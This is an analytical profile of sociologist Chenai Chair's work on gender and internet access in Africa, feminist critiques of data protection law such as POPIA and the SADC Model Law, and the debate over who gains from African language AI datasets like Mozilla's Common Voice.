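# Chenai Chair's public talks, interviews and articles on AI in Africa

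## From internet access to a first warning about AI, 2014 to 2018

Chenai Chair is a sociologist who has spoken and written about technology, gender and rights in Africa since the mid-2010s. She has degrees in gender studies, industrial relations and global studies from the University of Cape Town, and in 2014 she joined Research ICT Africa, a research institute in the same city. There she collected prepaid mobile prices from 50 African countries and did qualitative research on how people use phones and the internet, according to iWeek's *Chenai Chair*, a conference biography. This work was of most interest to regulators and other researchers. At the World Wide Web Foundation, a campaigning body co-founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, she managed research on gender and digital rights for an international public. Her work at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox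 browser, brought her closer to engineers. She was a fellow there in 2019 and 2020 and later became a senior programme officer, coordinating support for innovators in East and Southern Africa, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Chenai Chair*. She now directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds AI work in African languages, so she speaks to donors and to the people who build the systems.

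Chair's early work concerns the gender digital divide, the gap between men and women in access to and use of phones and the internet. In 2017, 24.9% of men and 18.6% of women in Africa used the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, so women were about a quarter less likely than men to be online. From 2014 to 2018, Chair gathered reasons to doubt that more masts and lower prices would close this gap, and she carried that doubt into her later work on AI.

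### Five women and their phones

For her master's thesis, *Mobile phones for development* (2014), Chair studied five women who ran informal businesses in three Cape Town townships, including Khayelitsha, one of the largest in South Africa. Two were hairdressers, two sold cooked meat and one owned a shebeen, an informal bar. *Using mobile phones for business* (2014), her article for the *South African Labour Bulletin*, describes how they used their phones. They rang suppliers and customers who owed them money, which saved walking from house to house to collect it. Women whose phones could go online advertised on Facebook and WhatsApp, which worked as a neighbourhood notice board, and satisfied customers passed on the women's numbers.

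She was equally interested in the limits. None of the women searched the web for business information, and none took mobile payments, even though they handled cash in high-crime areas and mobile money had already caught on in East Africa. All five used MTN, then one of the most expensive networks in the country, and those with internet phones were not buying the data bundles that would have cut their costs.

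In her thesis abstract, Chair concluded that phones had helped the women improve their businesses. Her conclusion in the article was more cautious and better supported, because none of the five women kept records and she had no way to measure a gain. She did find a gap among the women. The owner of a basic phone relied on word of mouth, while her neighbour with an internet phone picked up local news and customers online. The study included no men, so it could not measure a gap between the sexes.

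TechCabal's 2025 profile, *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn’t just tech*, added a finding from Khayelitsha. It reported that men in these households often dictated how women used their phones, even phones the women had bought themselves. "Technology is never just about the gadget," Chair told the magazine. This finding is not in the 2014 article or the thesis abstract, and in the article Chair mentioned only one of the five as living with a partner. The men could have been fathers, brothers or sons, so her recollection may well be right. A larger study that began two years after the thesis offers firmer evidence of men's control over women's phone use.

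### "Access and Beyond"

In November 2016, Research ICT Africa ran Mozilla-funded focus groups in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Chair wrote up the results in "Access and Beyond", a series of five columns for GenderIT, a feminist website on internet policy. GenderIT's *Feminist talk* page shows between 5,988 and 7,127 views for each column, though this doesn't show how many people read them.

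The researchers spoke to 409 people in 41 focus groups, from city neighbourhoods to remote villages. Eleven groups were for women only and nine for men only. The main question was whether people who get part of the internet free or cheaply through subsidised data ever move on to the rest of it. Focus groups can show why people do something but not how many do it, and Chair told her readers not to generalise the findings to a whole country, let alone to Africa. Research ICT Africa used the groups partly to find questions for its 2017 household survey.

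Participants in all four countries raised the cost of data. A gigabyte of prepaid data cost US$7.49 in South Africa, the most expensive of the four, and US$1.49 in Egypt, the cheapest country that Research ICT Africa tracked. Many participants could not afford a monthly bundle, so they bought daily or weekly ones, which were worse value but required less cash at once. A man in rural Kenya could afford 20 shillings a day, about US$0.20, and divided it between Facebook and WhatsApp.

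These habits were relevant to an ongoing dispute over Facebook's Free Basics, which let people open a small set of websites without paying for data, a practice known as zero-rating. Defenders saw it as a first step online for the poor, while critics saw a breach of net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike, and feared that new users would never get past the free sites. Chair knew the argument well from sitting on net neutrality panels in Addis Ababa, in Brazil and at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. Research ICT Africa's *Straight talk with young African leaders* (2016) records that she shared the 2016 RightsCon panel with entrepreneurs from Ghana, Zimbabwe and Uganda.

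The focus groups suggest that both camps had overrated Free Basics. Some participants had never heard of it, although their own operator offered it. Others distrusted anything free. Chair found that it mostly helped people who were already online to stretch their budgets, though Rwanda fitted this pattern less well than the other three countries. She also argued that high prices affect women most because women tend to earn less. That is plausible, but the focus groups did not measure it, and she left that to the household survey.

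According to the columns, men and women went online for much the same reasons: messages cost less than calls, and the internet was the quickest place to look for information or work. Their interests differed a little, with women mentioning fashion, shopping and health advice, and men mentioning betting and sport. Chair thought the difference between urban and rural participants mattered more, since urban participants of both sexes used a far wider range of content.

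Men and women described different barriers to using the internet. A Kenyan participant asked her group to imagine a village woman in a cybercafé at seven in the evening, when her family expects her at home cooking. Rural women reported partners who refused to let them use Facebook. Some women were jealous too, and one in deep rural South Africa had stopped her partner from using WhatsApp at night, then had to give it up herself. But rural participants spoke of a fear of violence, and in most cases the woman went offline to keep the peace. When strangers made sexual advances, men said they were irritated and blocked the sender, while one South African woman changed her phone number.

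Cheaper data does not address a husband's suspicion, so in the last column Chair asked for research on how families divide up work and time, and for training that covers privacy and safety as well as basic skills. People who had never been online put that training first, and several said nobody had taught them. Chair acknowledged that the researchers had not asked whether the partner with more power in a couple decided who logged off. They also had not looked at sexuality or included gender-diverse people, her term for those whose identity or expression falls outside the usual categories of man and woman.

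### Taking the evidence to Geneva

Chair brought this kind of evidence to the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners, in Geneva on 20 December 2017. She spoke twice that day. The morning session was on women's internet access. The organisers' own survey had drawn only 29 complete responses and very little information about rural women, and Chair could fill part of that gap.

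In the Internet Governance Forum transcript *BPF Best Practice Forum on Gender and Access* (2017), Chair reported on focus groups with people aged 15 to 24 in Tanzania, Rwanda and Nigeria. She said that people in rural Tanzania regarded young women as troublemakers who would probably get pregnant, and so put little into their schooling. In Nigeria, she said, parents kept watch on where young women went. Chair concluded that public access points such as libraries and free Wi-Fi are no use to a young woman whose parents do not trust her to go there and back. A year earlier, the programme of the Internet Governance Forum (2016) had listed her as a speaker on public Wi-Fi in developing countries. She added that most online content was in English, a language in which many of the young women were not comfortable.

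That afternoon she spoke in the main hall, in the forum's first main session on gender. "Not all women are the same," she said, according to Perera and Kee's session report, *Gender Inclusion and the Future of the Internet* (2017). She argued that policy researchers had compared women with men but had done much less to compare women with one another. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU, on the same panel, put the gender gap in Africa at about 25%. Chair's point was that a single figure like that hides the differences between a student in Lagos and a farmer's wife who shares a phone.

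The session was a sign that internet governance forums were paying more attention to gender. A researcher who attended the 2015 African forum in Addis Ababa had written in NGO Pulse's *Gender and Internet Governance in Africa* of the "near absence" of any gender perspective there. But Chair warned the audience in Geneva that national governments might keep ignoring the subject whatever a global forum did.

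By 2018 Chair was calling her approach feminist. With Sheena Magenya of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network that works on technology and social justice, she taught a class at the African School on Internet Governance, a training course for people who work on internet policy. Their slides, *Gender and internet governance* (Magenya and Chair, 2018), contrasted a "binary" approach with a feminist one. The binary approach treats women as one group and tries to get more of them online, into technology jobs and into policy meetings. A feminist approach, in Chair's usage, means asking who holds power over a technology, who is left out and who is harmed, and considering gender alongside race, class and sexuality. The slides applied this to the questions of who lays the cables, who sets the tariffs, and what people can do when a national identity database holds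 a mistake about them.

### The Khartoum article

The African Internet Governance Forum met in Khartoum from 4 to 6 November 2018, with more than 300 people from 26 countries attending, according to its official report (African Internet Governance Forum, 2018). AI and blockchain, the shared digital ledger best known from Bitcoin, had a combined ninety minutes on the final day. Chair responded in an undated article for the African School on Internet Governance's website, addressed to governments and other internet policymakers.

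She noted first that the panel was all male, and the moderator and all the speakers named in the official report were men. However, a panel on digital entrepreneurship the day before had consisted of three women, and gender did come up in the AI session. One of the men, Mohammed Yusuf, asked how developers could take it into account, and the session's recommendations included making gender "central to discussion". The recommendation didn't set a specific task or make anyone responsible for carrying it out.

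Chair's slides took a binary approach to gender by counting the men on a stage, but her other questions went further. She asked who designs and introduces AI systems in Africa, who writes the policy for them, and who will feel the effects most. She saw two dangers for women, which were machine learning designed without them in mind and the automation of low-end work that women mostly do. Both fears are reasonable, but she supported neither with an example from an African country.

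Chair's main request was for more evidence, which suggests she knew how thin it was. She called for baseline studies of how widely Africans were already using AI, and for policy based on the results. She wrote that few African governments were promoting AI research or use. Research ICT Africa planned a series of case studies, with AI and gender first on the list. Chair was not hostile to AI, and she cited a warning from Rediet Abebe, a co-founder of Black in AI, that a fixation on bias can make people miss the good that AI could do.

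Chair's last worry was that AI would become "another 'pink phone' solution". She did not explain the phrase, but in context she seems to be mocking products that companies adapt for women just by changing the colour. A pink phone does not lower the price of data or stop a husband from objecting to its use. An AI product could fail women in the same way if its makers advertised it to them without learning how they live.

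Participants in the Khartoum session also called for African developers to build voice recognition in African languages. Chair did not mention this in her 2018 article, but some years later very similar work became her job.

### Access first?

Most Africans were offline in 2018, so one could object that a debate about AI was a luxury and that getting people connected would be a better use of effort. The Khartoum session described connectivity and access as basic requirements for AI. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum's *Women IGF Summit* (2023) said that when you talk about digital rights to people who have no technology, "it's as if you are taking away something from them".

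Chair answered in the opening lines of the Khartoum article that Africa was still working on the access divide, but "we now need to find a seat at the table" where people were deciding about data-driven technology. She accepted that access matters but denied that it has to come first. Her own research partly supports her. If women who get online still face watchful partners and content in the wrong language, then waiting for full access will not settle who benefits. Research ICT Africa, her former employer, has since reported much the same. Its *Phones aren't enough* (2025) concluded that "access does not equal inclusion" and found that women were more likely to have men in the household monitor their devices. In legal scholarship, African Law Matters' *Rethinking Equality in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that access is too narrow a frame for understanding inequality.

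Still, none of that shows that AI deserves attention before the masts are built. There was a better argument in the slides on identity databases. A government can enter people in a biometric register, or a bank can score them for a loan, whether or not they have ever been online. Someone with no phone can lose a service because of an error in a system she has never seen. Chair did not make this argument in the Khartoum article, though it would have answered the objection more directly than the one she made.

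She also did not say what a ministry with a small budget should give up to study AI. But she was asking for very little. A survey of which AI systems are already in use costs almost nothing compared with a rural network, and a government could pay for it without delaying the network's construction.

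## Feminist arguments about AI, privacy and data protection, 2019 to 2024

From 2019, Chair worked on data protection law, the rules on what governments and companies may do with people's information. Her Mozilla fellowship paid for a study of how well the law in South Africa and the surrounding region protects women and gender-diverse people as AI spreads. She published the results on My Data Rights, a website she founded, and drew on them in talks and articles until 2024.

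In an early article for Mozilla, Chair wrote that she wanted data rights to attract as much public attention as #DataMustFall, a well-known South African campaign about the price of mobile data. A breach at one of the country's major banks had recently affected 1.7 million accounts. The government was preparing for a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", its name for growth driven by AI and automation, with a special commission and plans to teach children coding from the age of six. Chair complained that these plans dealt with jobs and growth but ignored the harm the technology could do in a very unequal country.

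### Ten experts and 25 activists

Chair interviewed ten people from technical, academic and legal circles who had worked on gender, privacy and data protection. She also surveyed 25 activists for gender and sexual justice, including researchers, media workers, a bookseller and providers of sexual health services. She found them by snowball sampling, in which participants refer the researcher to people they know. Her fullest account is *Gendered digital inequalities*, a chapter in the collection *Data Privacy* (2024), though the survey dates from 2020.

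Chair looked for cases of AI harming women in South Africa and found very few. Most of her examples came from Europe and America, such as airport body scanners that flag unusual bodies as a threat. So she gave activists five scenarios and asked how each might play out in their own country.

| Scenario | What the 25 activists answered |
|---|---|
| Companies and governments collect personal data | 24 worried about who could see it, 22 about its use and 21 about where it was stored |
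| Online tracking leads to targeted advertising | All knew of it |
| Algorithms discriminate, as when Amazon's hiring tool disfavoured women | Half knew of it, 18 were concerned about privacy and 22 thought it important in South Africa |
| Cameras and facial recognition spread | 20 feared for their privacy and 16 thought cameras useful against crime |
| A leak exposes someone's sexual orientation or location | All knew of it and 24 wanted to know what to do about it |

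The activists knew least about discrimination by algorithms, the scenario that depends most on AI, whereas leaks and stalking can happen without it. A few participants described things that were already happening. One, who worked on gender identity, received advertisements and spam that amounted to harassment. Another said that women who searched online for an abortion seemed to end up with illegal providers. Chair did not check these accounts, but they are the closest the study comes to South African evidence.

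The survey shows what well-informed people feared, but not how often AI harms anyone, because the participants had recruited one another and were responding to examples that Chair had chosen. Mozilla Foundation overstated her work when it announced that she had examined how the harms "are playing out in South Africa". Chair was more careful, and wrote that there was very little information on such harms anywhere in Africa.

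### Consent from people who cannot refuse

Chair tested two legal texts. The first, South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), came fully into effect in July 2020, and organisations had a year to comply. The second is the Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law, a non-binding template for national laws. Ministers from the 16-state bloc adopted it in 2012.

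POPIA requires consent to be "voluntary, specific, and informed". The Model Law has a similar definition and requires written consent for sensitive data. In *Does data protection safeguard against gender-based risks in Southern Africa?*, a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Chair (2021) objected that these definitions assume two parties of equal power. Someone who needs a social grant cannot refuse to hand over her data, because it is used to decide whether she gets the money. Chair's example was the South African grants agency and its contractor, Cash Paymaster Services, a case in which she said recipients' data had been exploited. She borrowed from feminist thinking about sex, in which consent is mutual, ongoing and dependent on both people being free to say no, and clicking "accept" meets none of these conditions.

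This describes the grant applicant's position well, but it is less clear what the law should do about it. A court could already hold that consent given under such pressure was not voluntary. Chair also wrote, mistakenly, that POPIA allows processing only with consent. Section 11 gives other grounds, including a public body's need to carry out its legal duties. The applicant is therefore worse off than Chair suggested, because the agency may not have to ask her at all. Strict limits on what the agency collects and passes on would help her more. POPIA has rules of this kind, and Chair listed them, but she built her argument on consent.

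Staying out of the database is also a weak remedy. *Beneficial Visibility*, a later case study of women in South Africa's digitised welfare system, argued for including women on fairly negotiated terms.

### Decisions made by machine

Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions with legal consequences that are based solely on the automated processing of someone's personal information. It covers profiles of a person's creditworthiness, health or performance at work, among other things. Chair thought the section was important, especially for banking, where five of her participants named racial and gender discrimination as a major concern. One expected Black women to "stand no chance" when applying for loans.

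The word "solely" limits the protection. If a clerk approves whatever score the computer produces, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The section also does not help a woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job because an algorithm showed it to men, since she does not know there was anything to challenge. Section 69 restricts unsolicited electronic marketing, but Chair found that it did not cover the profiling behind targeted advertisements. She therefore asked organisations that use automated systems to publish reports on those systems and their effects on gender and sexual minorities.

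Her other, more fundamental objection is that data protection law mainly protects information about identifiable people. Suppose a lender removes the names from its old loan records and trains a model on them. If the lender used to treat women in a township as bad risks, the model can learn to do the same, even for a woman whose details were never in the records. Removing the names doesn't protect her from this. Theilen, Baur and colleagues made much the same point in *Feminist data protection*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, where they wrote that data from one person can lead to conclusions about a whole group.

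Chair overstated this when she wrote that AI data sets consist of non-identifiable data, since many contain faces, voices or names. The law also applies again once the lender scores a named applicant, and section 71 may then help the applicant. But she would still have trouble proving that the model treats women worse, which is a good reason for the audits Chair recommended.

### Where the laws mention gender

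Chair's criticism of how the two texts treat gender is uneven. She said POPIA's use of "he" and "she" discriminates against people who identify as neither, and noted that a parliamentary committee had agreed in 2020 to use non-binary language in a cybercrime bill. Parliament could easily make the same change to POPIA, but Chair did not show that anyone had lost protection because of this wording.

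The list of sensitive data matters more, because data on it gets stricter treatment. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes sex life and sexual orientation but not gender. The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection includes sex life but not gender, according to IGF's *Assessing Adequacy of DP laws*. The SADC Model Law does list gender, and Chair credited it for this in 2021, though she thought it recognised only men and women. In the later chapter she wrote that the laws treated sex life, rather than gender, as sensitive. Her table in that chapter puts gender on the Model Law's list, so the 2021 account is better.

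To show why the law should list gender as sensitive data, Chair cited cases of men stalking women who had left their details for Covid-19 contact tracing. But a stalker needs a phone number, and the law could list gender as sensitive without making phone numbers any harder to get. The listing might also make it harder to audit AI for bias. The Model Law requires written consent for sensitive data, and an auditor checking whether a bank's model rejects more women has to know which applicants are women. Chair wanted such audits but did not discuss this conflict. She was later a reviewer of Bobina (2024), in *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*, which proposes an Afro-feminist approach to governing gender data.

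### Section 15(4)

Chair's most serious criticism is of section 15(4) of the Model Law, an exception to the protection of data on people's sex lives. It allows an association or public-interest organisation to process this data if the organisation's main purpose is the "evaluation, guidance and treatment" of people "whose sexual conduct can be qualified as an offence". A public body must also have recognised and subsidised the organisation for this purpose.

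Chair asked what counts as an offence, and in 2021 she named Namibia, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe as SADC members that criminalised certain sex acts to suppress particular groups. Sex work was also a crime in parts of the region, and in Malawi, Zambia and Lesotho a woman could be prosecuted for obscenity over an intimate picture of herself. Chair read the clause as allowing an organisation to keep files on all these people to "treat" them. She found no earlier criticism of the clause from digital rights groups or the queer community.

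A more innocent reading is that the clause lets clinics that treat rapists and child abusers keep the patient records they need. Chair attributed the wording to consultations within the region, but Belgium's privacy law already contained almost the same clause for centres that treat sex offenders, which supports this reading. The clause is also narrow, since it gives nothing to the police and only organisations with public recognition and money can use it.

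However, the words take their meaning from each country's criminal law, and they don't require a conviction or limit the clause to violent or abusive conduct. They describe sex offenders in Belgium, but they also describe gay men in a country that punishes gay sex between consenting adults, where a state-funded body offering to "cure" them could qualify. Chair's reading is therefore sound for such countries, even if nobody intended it. The clause's Belgian origin also supports her wider case against borrowing European rules without checking them against local law. The drafters could have avoided the problem by limiting the clause to people convicted of abuse or of sex without consent.

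Chair overstated some details. In her chapter, she wrote that the clause covers behaviour "deemed harmful to society" and objected that the Model Law does not define harm, but under the wording she quoted, the test is whether the conduct is an offence. In the 2021 paper, she compared the danger to what happened in 2014, when American federal authorities seized Redbook, an online community of sex workers. That was a police operation, which section 15(4) would not authorise. She also gave no example of a country that had copied the clause, so the risk she identified was still hypothetical.

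### Activists, academics and developers

At the 2019 Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, Chair was a discussant when Anja Kovacs presented research on the body as data, according to IGF's *DC Gender and Internet Governance* (2019). The idea is that information about a person is part of her, so misusing it is closer to assault than to theft. Chair adopted this idea and criticised the legal term "data subject" for making people sound as if they had no bodies.

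Chair wrote a series for activists on the website GenderIT, which had already published her columns on internet access. GenderIT announced three parts, but its page for Chair lists only two. In the first, she used the pandemic to explain why privacy mattered, and in the second, she argued that a feminist approach was the only way to do research on AI. That claim is too strong. A feminist approach led Chair to ask who was in a position to refuse consent, but a statistician with no interest in feminism could still find out whether a bank's model turns down more women.

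Chair, by then Mozilla's special advisor on innovation in Africa, presented the fellowship study to academics at the University of Cape Town, her old university. The talk was part of HUMA's *Ataya* seminar series, in which the audience looks at a piece of work beforehand and then discusses it with its creator. HUMA's summary gives as much space to using technology to "dismantle barriers of oppression" as to the harm technology does. Some feminist scholars are less hopeful. Theilen and colleagues wrote that, from a feminist standpoint, people should oppose certain technologies altogether. Their example was facial recognition, where greater accuracy could make things worse for the groups under surveillance.

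In a podcast interview in August 2024, Chair advised developers to build technology with communities and to consider how it would affect marginalised groups, according to the notes for Civic Tech in Africa's *A feminist approach to data privacy*. This advice is sensible but much less specific than her chapter, where she had asked for impact assessments that take account of gender and for explanations of automated decisions.

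### "Consent by force"

In June 2022 Chair published a second study, this time about people's own experiences. *Where My Data At?* (Chair and Mhaka, 2022) began with an online panel called "Accept or Decline the cookies?" and a survey of 64 self-described African feminists from 14 countries. Chair and Tinatswe Mhaka, a Zimbabwean lawyer, then worked for two weeks with ten feminists from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They had wanted four from each country, but some dropped out.

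The ten participants each kept a diary of a day online, searched for their own names and discussed the results. Several found articles or websites that used their information without their consent. Chair and Mhaka combined all ten participants' diaries and reflections into one composite character, Nomalanga, who works on safe abortion and LGBTQI+ rights in what she mockingly calls a "Christian nation" and wonders how to protect her information. One participant had seen members of a chat group share a picture of an LGBTQIA person to stir up hatred, and now thought self-censorship was safest.

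One survey participant described accepting an app's terms as "consent by force". Many of the women needed WhatsApp and similar services for their jobs and activism, so they could not stop using them. These accounts are better evidence for Chair's argument about consent than anything in the first study, because the participants described their own choices. The survey also extends the argument from grant applicants to educated activists with several apps to choose from.

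The 2022 study discusses AI less. While 86% of survey respondents knew about online gender-based violence that uses personal data, such as publishing someone's private details, only 56% knew that a service might discriminate by gender or sexuality, for example in health care that relies on patient data. Chair and Mhaka saw online violence as a way to interest other activists, who were already organising against violence offline. They proposed a network of African feminists, a data manifesto and a record of harms in local languages. The record would have helped most, since it could have supplied the cases Chair had failed to find in 2020.

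### Local laws or common ones

In the podcast Chair argued for data protection laws that suit each country's circumstances. Her reasons, which she had set out in 2021, were that African governments have worked harder at matching the GDPR than at finding out what their own citizens need, because Europe is Africa's largest trading partner and the GDPR reaches companies outside Europe. The European Commission also helped to fund the programme that produced the SADC Model Law. The African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms Coalition's *Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Africa* (2021) describes the GDPR as a model for African laws and says that Namibia used a Council of Europe convention for its draft.

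The case for common rules is partly commercial. A company that works in all 16 SADC states would rather follow one law than 16, and shared rules make it easier to send data across borders. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) found that states had been slow to ratify the Malabo Convention, and one interviewee said they were missing the chance to form a single digital market. At least 12 SADC states had some kind of data protection law by 2023, compared with the seven Chair counted in 2021, but a non-binding model cannot require those laws to be consistent.

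Common rules can also benefit ordinary users. Chair and Mhaka read the privacy policy of Zambia's national broadcaster and found that it gave European residents the right to see, correct and delete their information, but they could not tell whether Zambians had the same right. The policy shows how far African organisations go to satisfy Europe, as Chair argued, but it also shows how a strong law covering many countries can help the people it protects. A small country's regulator has much less influence over a large foreign platform.

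Local circumstances can also be the problem. Where most voters want gay sex to remain a crime, a law that closely follows local opinion may protect gay people less than an imported one. Chair seems to have recognised this, since for section 15(4) she recommended the Yogyakarta Principles, an international statement on how human rights apply to sexual orientation and gender identity. So her real objection was to who writes the common rules and whom the writers have in mind.

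In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) similarly argued for a minimum of rights shared by all countries, and for cooperation among poorer countries so that they can negotiate standards instead of importing them. Such a minimum would leave room for the local detail that Chair wanted, but it would also need enforcement. One of Chair's participants pointed out in 2020 that South Africa's regulator would have no enforcement powers until 2021, which left "few remedies at all". A week after Chair's podcast interview, the same programme discussed whether Africa's data protection authorities are independent enough.

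POPIA is still South Africa's general data protection law in 2026. The government published a framework for a national AI policy in 2024, but it does not give a rejected loan applicant a right she can enforce in court. Adams and colleagues reviewed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that 55 had a law, policy or other framework on gender and AI, 29 more than in their first edition. Only 24 of the 55 showed any sign of putting it into practice. The Americas and Europe gave gender the most priority. Only 18% of countries required their governments to disclose the algorithms they use, so in most countries a woman who suspects that a state system has treated her unfairly may be unable to find out that it exists.

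## Who gains from African language data: the argument up to February 2026

Chair began helping to build language technology in 2021, when she joined the team behind Common Voice, a project Mozilla started in 2017 to collect speech for training voice software. Volunteers read sentences aloud on its website, and other volunteers check the recordings. Nobody has to register or give a name (Olasoji, 2021, *Hey Siri, Learn to Speak Kinyarwanda*). The recordings form a language dataset, a collection of recorded speech or text used to train or test AI systems.

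At the time, the three leading voice assistants supported no African languages. Amazon and Google declined to comment on this for Quartz's *Siri and Alexa still don't support African languages*, and Apple did not reply. Common Voice had three African languages: Kabyle, Luganda and Kinyarwanda. About 840 people had donated 1,700 hours of Kinyarwanda, many at events modelled on umuganda, Rwanda's monthly day of community work. A start-up was already using the recordings for a chatbot that gave out Covid-19 information.

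Chair's team set out to do the same for Kiswahili, which has about 100 million speakers in East Africa. The Gates Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and the British foreign ministry contributed $3.4 million, according to Mozilla's *Announcing Partnership to Grow Kiswahili Data Set*.

### Open to everyone

In 2021 Chair wanted two things from Common Voice that can conflict. She told Olasoji that the ideal was voice data "that can be used by anyone". She told Quartz that giant international companies should not dictate how technology uses language, and that "the guardianship should be with actual people who speak these languages". But Common Voice has released its recordings under CC0, a legal tool for giving up one's rights in a work, so a start-up in Kigali and Amazon can both use them for free. Under CC0, speakers have no way to refuse a user, which they would need to be able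 to do as guardians.

Chair seems to have meant that speakers would keep control by building their own products, which was plausible while large companies showed little interest in Africa. She told Good News Network that voice services could make online banking and government services easier to use, and that illiteracy was a problem among farmers and women. Mozilla later gave grants to projects such as ChamaChat, a Kenyan chatbot that replies by voice in Kiswahili, according to Speech Technology's *Mozilla's Common Voice Project Supports Projects in Africa*.

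She also told Olasoji that the project collected little personal information and kept it anonymous. However, anyone who knows a speaker's voice or has another recording to compare can still identify them. The notes to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) forbid users to identify the speakers, which is sensible but depends on users obeying the rule.

Her other concern was women's voices, because voice recognition tends to work better for men. According to the Mozilla Foundation, she helped her colleague Rebecca Ryakitimbo with a plan to recruit more women and gender-diverse people. In *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, a later release of the Kiswahili data, women recorded 37% of the clips and men 34%, with no gender given for the rest. The Kiswahili team did well, given that the project's English recordings had more male contributors than female, although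 a count of clips doesn't show how many women took part. By March 2026, 1,518 people had recorded 1,064 hours of Kiswahili, but volunteers had validated only 392 hours.

### "Follow the money"

By early 2026 Chair was running the Masakhane African Languages Hub and sounded much warier. Alix Dunn, host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, interviewed her for "Reframing Impact", a series by the podcast's parent organisation, The Maybe, and two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Aapti Institute. Each of the twelve interviews examined a term that the makers thought governments and companies were emptying of meaning, and Chair's was "linguistic diversity". The makers released the series just before the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which Dunn expected some 40,000 people to attend. It was for campaigners and researchers who were going to the summit or following it from home and already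 distrusted the official rhetoric.

The interview exists in two edited versions. AI Now published a transcript, Chair's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), and Dunn used passages in Computer Says Maybe's *Lingo Bingo at the India AI Summit* (2026). Each includes remarks that the other lacks, and some of these differences are important.

Chair started from the premise that speakers of African languages had wanted this technology for years. Before the pandemic, she said, anyone who raised AI in Africa was "laughed out of rooms" because the continent still had an access problem. Companies had the data but did not care about the market. They care now, she said, and "if you follow the money, you will see why".

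The companies' silence in 2021 supports the first half of this. The second half is a guess about motives, and Chair offered no sales figures or company plans to back it. However, Deshni Govender of GIZ told a session at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum that Google had given GhanaNLP, a group working on Ghanaian languages, a grant with few conditions, according to IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025). Chair's advice also applies to her own employer, since the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* names Google's charitable arm and Microsoft as partners in one of its funding programmes. She did not mention this in either version of the interview.

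### Surveillance, politics and visas

Chair warned that language data could increase surveillance, because states and companies would "better understand how people are talking in their languages". She gave no example, but phone tapping is a plausible one. To monitor calls in a minority language, police need officers who speak it, and each officer can listen to only one call at a time. With speech recognition, the police could transcribe thousands of calls and search them for a name.

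This danger extends to everyone who speaks the language, including people who never donated a recording, so a ban on identifying the volunteers does not remove it. Chair pointed out that some countries had not finished their data protection and access to information laws. Such laws would restrain companies more than security services. South Africa's POPIA, for example, leaves much national security work to other legislation. The makers also cannot keep the benefit without the risk, because software that can process a farmer's question about seed prices can also transcribe her calls.

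She also said, again without naming a country, that a rush for data could worsen political tension in countries that favour some languages over others. Common Voice's own $3.4 million went to Kiswahili, one of the largest languages on the continent, though Chair told Good News Network in 2021 that other African languages would follow. Speakers of a small language who wait ten years for their turn have a real grievance, but a government that ignores their language in schools and courts has probably done more to cause the tension than any dataset. In the podcast, Chair gave the more hopeful example of some small communities that had digitised their languages themselves because their governments would not pay.

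Those communities may then miss the meetings where others make the rules, because a visa comes too late or the flight costs too much. Joining by video solves part of this problem, and three of the six panellists introduced at the start of the 2025 forum session did so. But Dunn described the Delhi summit as a set of conversations followed by side conversations and closed-door ones, and people attending online rarely get into those later conversations.

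### A name from nowhere

Chair gave one concrete example of bad technology. A generative AI platform had given her a name that sounded familiar in her own language. When she asked where it came from, she learned only that it sounded African. "It was just a bunch of syllables put together," she said, and she laughed about it.

Chair blamed companies that are "hoovering up" data without understanding the culture. A shortage of data may be equally to blame. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion web documents in languages other than English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). A model trained on little text in a language can pick up its sounds without learning which names people use. If that explains the invented name, it is an argument for collecting more data, which is in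 some tension with Chair's warnings about the rush to collect.

It is also a single anecdote about an unnamed product. Chair noticed the mistake because she knew the language, but a user in Norway would probably have accepted the name. In the podcast, she said that people need to evaluate whether these companies' products really work. The AI Now version leaves this out, although it is the most practical thing she said about the problem.

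### When elders refuse

Some people do not want their language digitised at all. Chair said in the podcast that she had seen this happen, though she could not remember which language. Younger speakers may want to record a language because it connects them to their families, while older relatives say "absolutely not".

The two versions of the interview give different reasons for the elders' refusal. According to the AI Now transcript, they may fear that "it's personal". In the podcast, Chair recalled someone on an earlier project who feared that people could use a recorded voice for witchcraft, and she called this "a valid point". Cutting this from the transcript makes the objection milder and easier to answer. A project can address a worry about privacy by removing names, but that won't reassure a person who thinks the voice itself gives others power over them. Listeners who don't believe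 in witchcraft may share some of the worry, since software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording.

Chair said that a refusal "has to be recorded and it has to be clear", and that the people collecting data must accept it. She admitted that this creates "a vacuum of governance", because others will still push to digitise the language, and said, "I don't have the answer." Her team often asks who owns a language and who can give permission.

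The law is little help, because copyright covers recordings and texts but not languages themselves. Suppose the elders of a village refuse to be recorded, but a granddaughter in the city wants to record herself. If each person decides alone, the project can use only her recordings. But software trained on her voice may also understand the elders, so their refusal protects their voices but not their language. If the elders decide for everyone, she loses the chance to do something that matters to her with a language that is also hers.

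At the 2025 forum session, Melissa Omino, a Kenyan intellectual property lawyer, suggested that projects consult the community before asking individuals to agree, and that communities be able to veto harmful uses. Because the veto would apply to uses rather than to recording itself, the elders could block a sale to the police without stopping the granddaughter from taking part. It would not satisfy an elder who wants no recording to exist.

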